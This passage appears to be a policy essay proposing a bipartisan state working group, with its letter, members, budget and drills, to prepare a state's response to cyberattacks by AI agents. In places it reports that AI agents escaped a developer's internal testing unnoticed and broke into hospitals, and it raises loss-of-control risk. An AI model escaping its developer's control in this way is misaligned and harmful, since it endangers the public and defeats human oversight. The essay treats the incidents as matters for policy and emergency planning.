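In California, by contrast, a governor who restricts AI companies puts the state's budget at risk. AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the US total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half of that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investment helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

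Most other states get little of that money but would still have to pay if AI agents broke into their hospitals, so caution is cheaper for them. They already pay to recover from ordinary cyberattacks, and a state could add up those bills from its own accounts. A working group could start from that total, though it covers only the milder end of AI risk.

### What a state can decide for itself

State legislatures write most criminal law and pay for their own prisons, so a justice reinvestment working group could recommend almost anything. On AI, one state's rules can affect developers everywhere. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers will use their most advanced models there as well as elsewhere. A fourth state that copied their duties would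 add little.

Federal law could also replace those duties. SB 53 already lets the emergency office accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and New York's new office can do the same, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Congress may go further and bar states from adding their own requirements.

But a state will still run its own emergency services, sign its own contracts and decide how its agencies use AI. It also regulates many hospitals and utilities. These powers are more modest than the power to regulate OpenAI, but a state can use them without federal approval.

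### A trial in one state

The trial described here was devised for this reference, and no state or provider has proposed it. It keeps the parts of justice reinvestment that seem to have worked and asks a group to study something a state already controls, its own response to a cyberattack carried out by AI agents.

California would be a poor place to try it. Newsom has already received advice from four experts, including Jason Goldman, who worked in the Obama White House, and Alondra Nelson, who worked in Biden's. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents their recommendations alongside an attack on President Trump. The recommendations may be good, but Republican legislators have little reason to trust them. A state where each party controls a chamber or the governorship would be a fairer test, because neither party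 could pass a bill alone.

#### The letter and the members

The governor would sign the letter of request with the majority and minority leaders of both chambers. In justice reinvestment the minority leaders' signatures were optional, and requiring them here would stop one party from claiming the project. The heads of emergency management and the state's computer security office would also sign, since their offices hold the records. The letter would be public. It would list the members' names, the funders and the questions, and would contain no promises about new laws.

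The group would have 15 members:

- six legislators, three from each party;
- the heads of emergency management and computer security, and someone from the governor's office;
- a National Guard cyber officer and someone from the attorney general's office;
- managers from a hospital, a power company, a water utility and a county government, who would have to carry out any plan.

AI companies and safety campaigners would give evidence in public but would not have seats on the working group. Prosecutors usually did have seats on justice reinvestment working groups, because they could defeat a bill. An AI company could also try to defeat a bill, but it has less reason to oppose a plan for the state's own hospitals.

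#### Questions for six months

The letter would set four questions:

1. If AI agents began breaking into hospitals and water systems tonight, who would notice first, whom would they call, and how many hours would pass before the others had a warning?
2. Which companies would have to tell the state, and under what law or contract?
3. What could the state disconnect, and which services would stop if it did?
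4. What would change if no person were directing the agents?

The analysts could answer most of this from the state's logs of past cyberattacks, its contracts with software suppliers, and its lists of the AI systems that agencies use. They would add a short chronology of the 2026 break-ins containing only facts that the company, the victim and the outside investigators all accept. They would list disputed points separately, with each side's version.

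The last question matters most for AI risk. A state can threaten a criminal gang with arrest or ask a foreign government to stop. Neither would help if the agents came out of a company's test without the company noticing, as happened in July. The state might then need to call the developer, and the group could find out whether anyone in the state knows whom to call.

#### Analysts and budget

The work would take 15 months: three to collect records, six for the meetings, and six to help during the legislative session. It would need four staff: a security analyst, an emergency planner, a lawyer and someone to run the meetings. At $180,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost $900,000. Four emergency drills at $75,000 each would add $300,000, an independent evaluator $150,000, and travel and meetings $50,000. The total of $1.4 million is about 50% more than the roughly $925,000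 that justice reinvestment spent on policy development in each state.

The state and three foundations would each pay a quarter of the cost, or $350,000. No AI company could contribute. The Council of State Governments could host the group, since both Republican and Democratic states already belong to it, but it would have to hire the security analyst from elsewhere.

#### What would count as success

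The letter would set two measures of success before the work began. Passing a bill would not be one of them, because states passed many justice reinvestment laws and researchers still can't tell how much most of them achieved.

An outside team would run a surprise drill before the group met and another, with a different scenario, at the end. In each, it would time how long the state took to warn every hospital and utility at risk. If that took 36 hours in the first drill, the target for the second would be 18. Because people do better the second time just from practice, the team would run the same two drills in a neighbouring state that had no working group. The trial would succeed only if the state with the working group improved more than its neighbour. This baseline would be measured, whereas the prison baselines were forecasts.

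The evaluator would also test whether the analysts had won trust. A randomly chosen half of the legislators outside the group would get a staff briefing before the final vote, and the rest would get one afterwards. All of them would answer the same factual questions and say whether they would ask these analysts for help again. The trial would pass if at least 60 percent of the briefed members in each party said yes. With 120 legislators outside the group, the comparison between the two halves could reliably detect only differences of at least about 25 percentage points. Detecting smaller effects would require running the trial in several states.

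### Why it might fail

#### The advice looks like a funder's agenda

Few people know enough about advanced AI to advise a state, and many of them have worked for the companies or for the main safety funders. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, for example, one of its 13 writers had joined Anthropic, two had joined Coefficient Giving, and one had joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't make the work wrong, but a sceptical legislator would notice them.

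Splitting the funding would help only a little, because an opponent could still say that all three foundations think alike. Choosing questions that require less of this expertise would help more. Questions about a hospital's phone list, for example, don't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence. Each party's leaders could also name one reviewer, who would see all the data and could publish a dissent with the final report. The analysts could give members two outside comparisons of the state laws, one from Carnegie and one from the American Enterprise Institute (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), a think tank that conservatives know well. But Nebraska's governor checked the providers with other Republicans before inviting them, and still lost faith in them when he disliked the results.

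#### Consensus leaves out the worst risks

Prison working groups mostly avoided sentences for violent crime, though these were a large part of the problem. An AI group could similarly agree on phone lists and never discuss loss of control.

SB 53 suggests that this worry is justified. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took companies' assessments of the models they use internally out of public view. Less than a year later, agents escaped from OpenAI's internal testing. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed industry lobbying for weakening the bill, so California's experience shows the effect of company pressure at least as much as the effect of seeking agreement.

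Agreement doesn't always produce a weak law. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for the audit requirement that California had dropped, and the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for it, according to the software company Airia (2026). Both votes took place in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack was publicly known. The final version of California's weaker law passed its Senate by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

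The trial also puts the hard question in the letter, so members can't quietly drop it, though they could still answer it badly. At minimum, the final report would have to describe the worst case that any three members thought plausible and list what the state could not do about it, but those three could not force a recommendation.

#### Washington overrides the result

A federal ban on state rules for AI developers would undercut an ordinary AI working group but do little harm to this trial, because emergency plans and state contracts don't regulate developers. The ban could matter for the second question, because if the group found that no company had to warn the state, the obvious remedy would be a reporting law, which Congress might forbid. The state could instead require warnings in its own contracts, but that would cover only the companies it buys from.

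The drawback of this protection is that the trial avoids the decisions that matter most. If a new model is dangerous, a well-trained emergency office in one state can limit the damage but can't stop the model's release. People who think the main task is to control developers may reasonably see the trial as a distraction. The best reply is that both parties must trust a group of analysts before they will take its advice on harder questions, and it is easier to test that trust on a simpler question.

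#### The method is too slow

Newsom ordered his recommendations on September 18 and published them on November 18. The trial would take 15 months, and AI systems may change a great deal in that time. Some of the group's findings would be out of date before the legislature voted.

The slowness of the process is probably the hardest objection to answer, because members come to trust the figures in the same meetings that slow it down. Delay matters less for emergency planning than it would for other subjects, since hospitals and utilities will need a quick warning whatever the next model can do. The staff could also report after the first drill, in the second month, and agencies could fix simple problems without waiting for a law. But Newsom's recommendations include limiting AI systems that design their own successors, and a legislature would need an answer on a question like that sooner than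 this kind of working group could give one.
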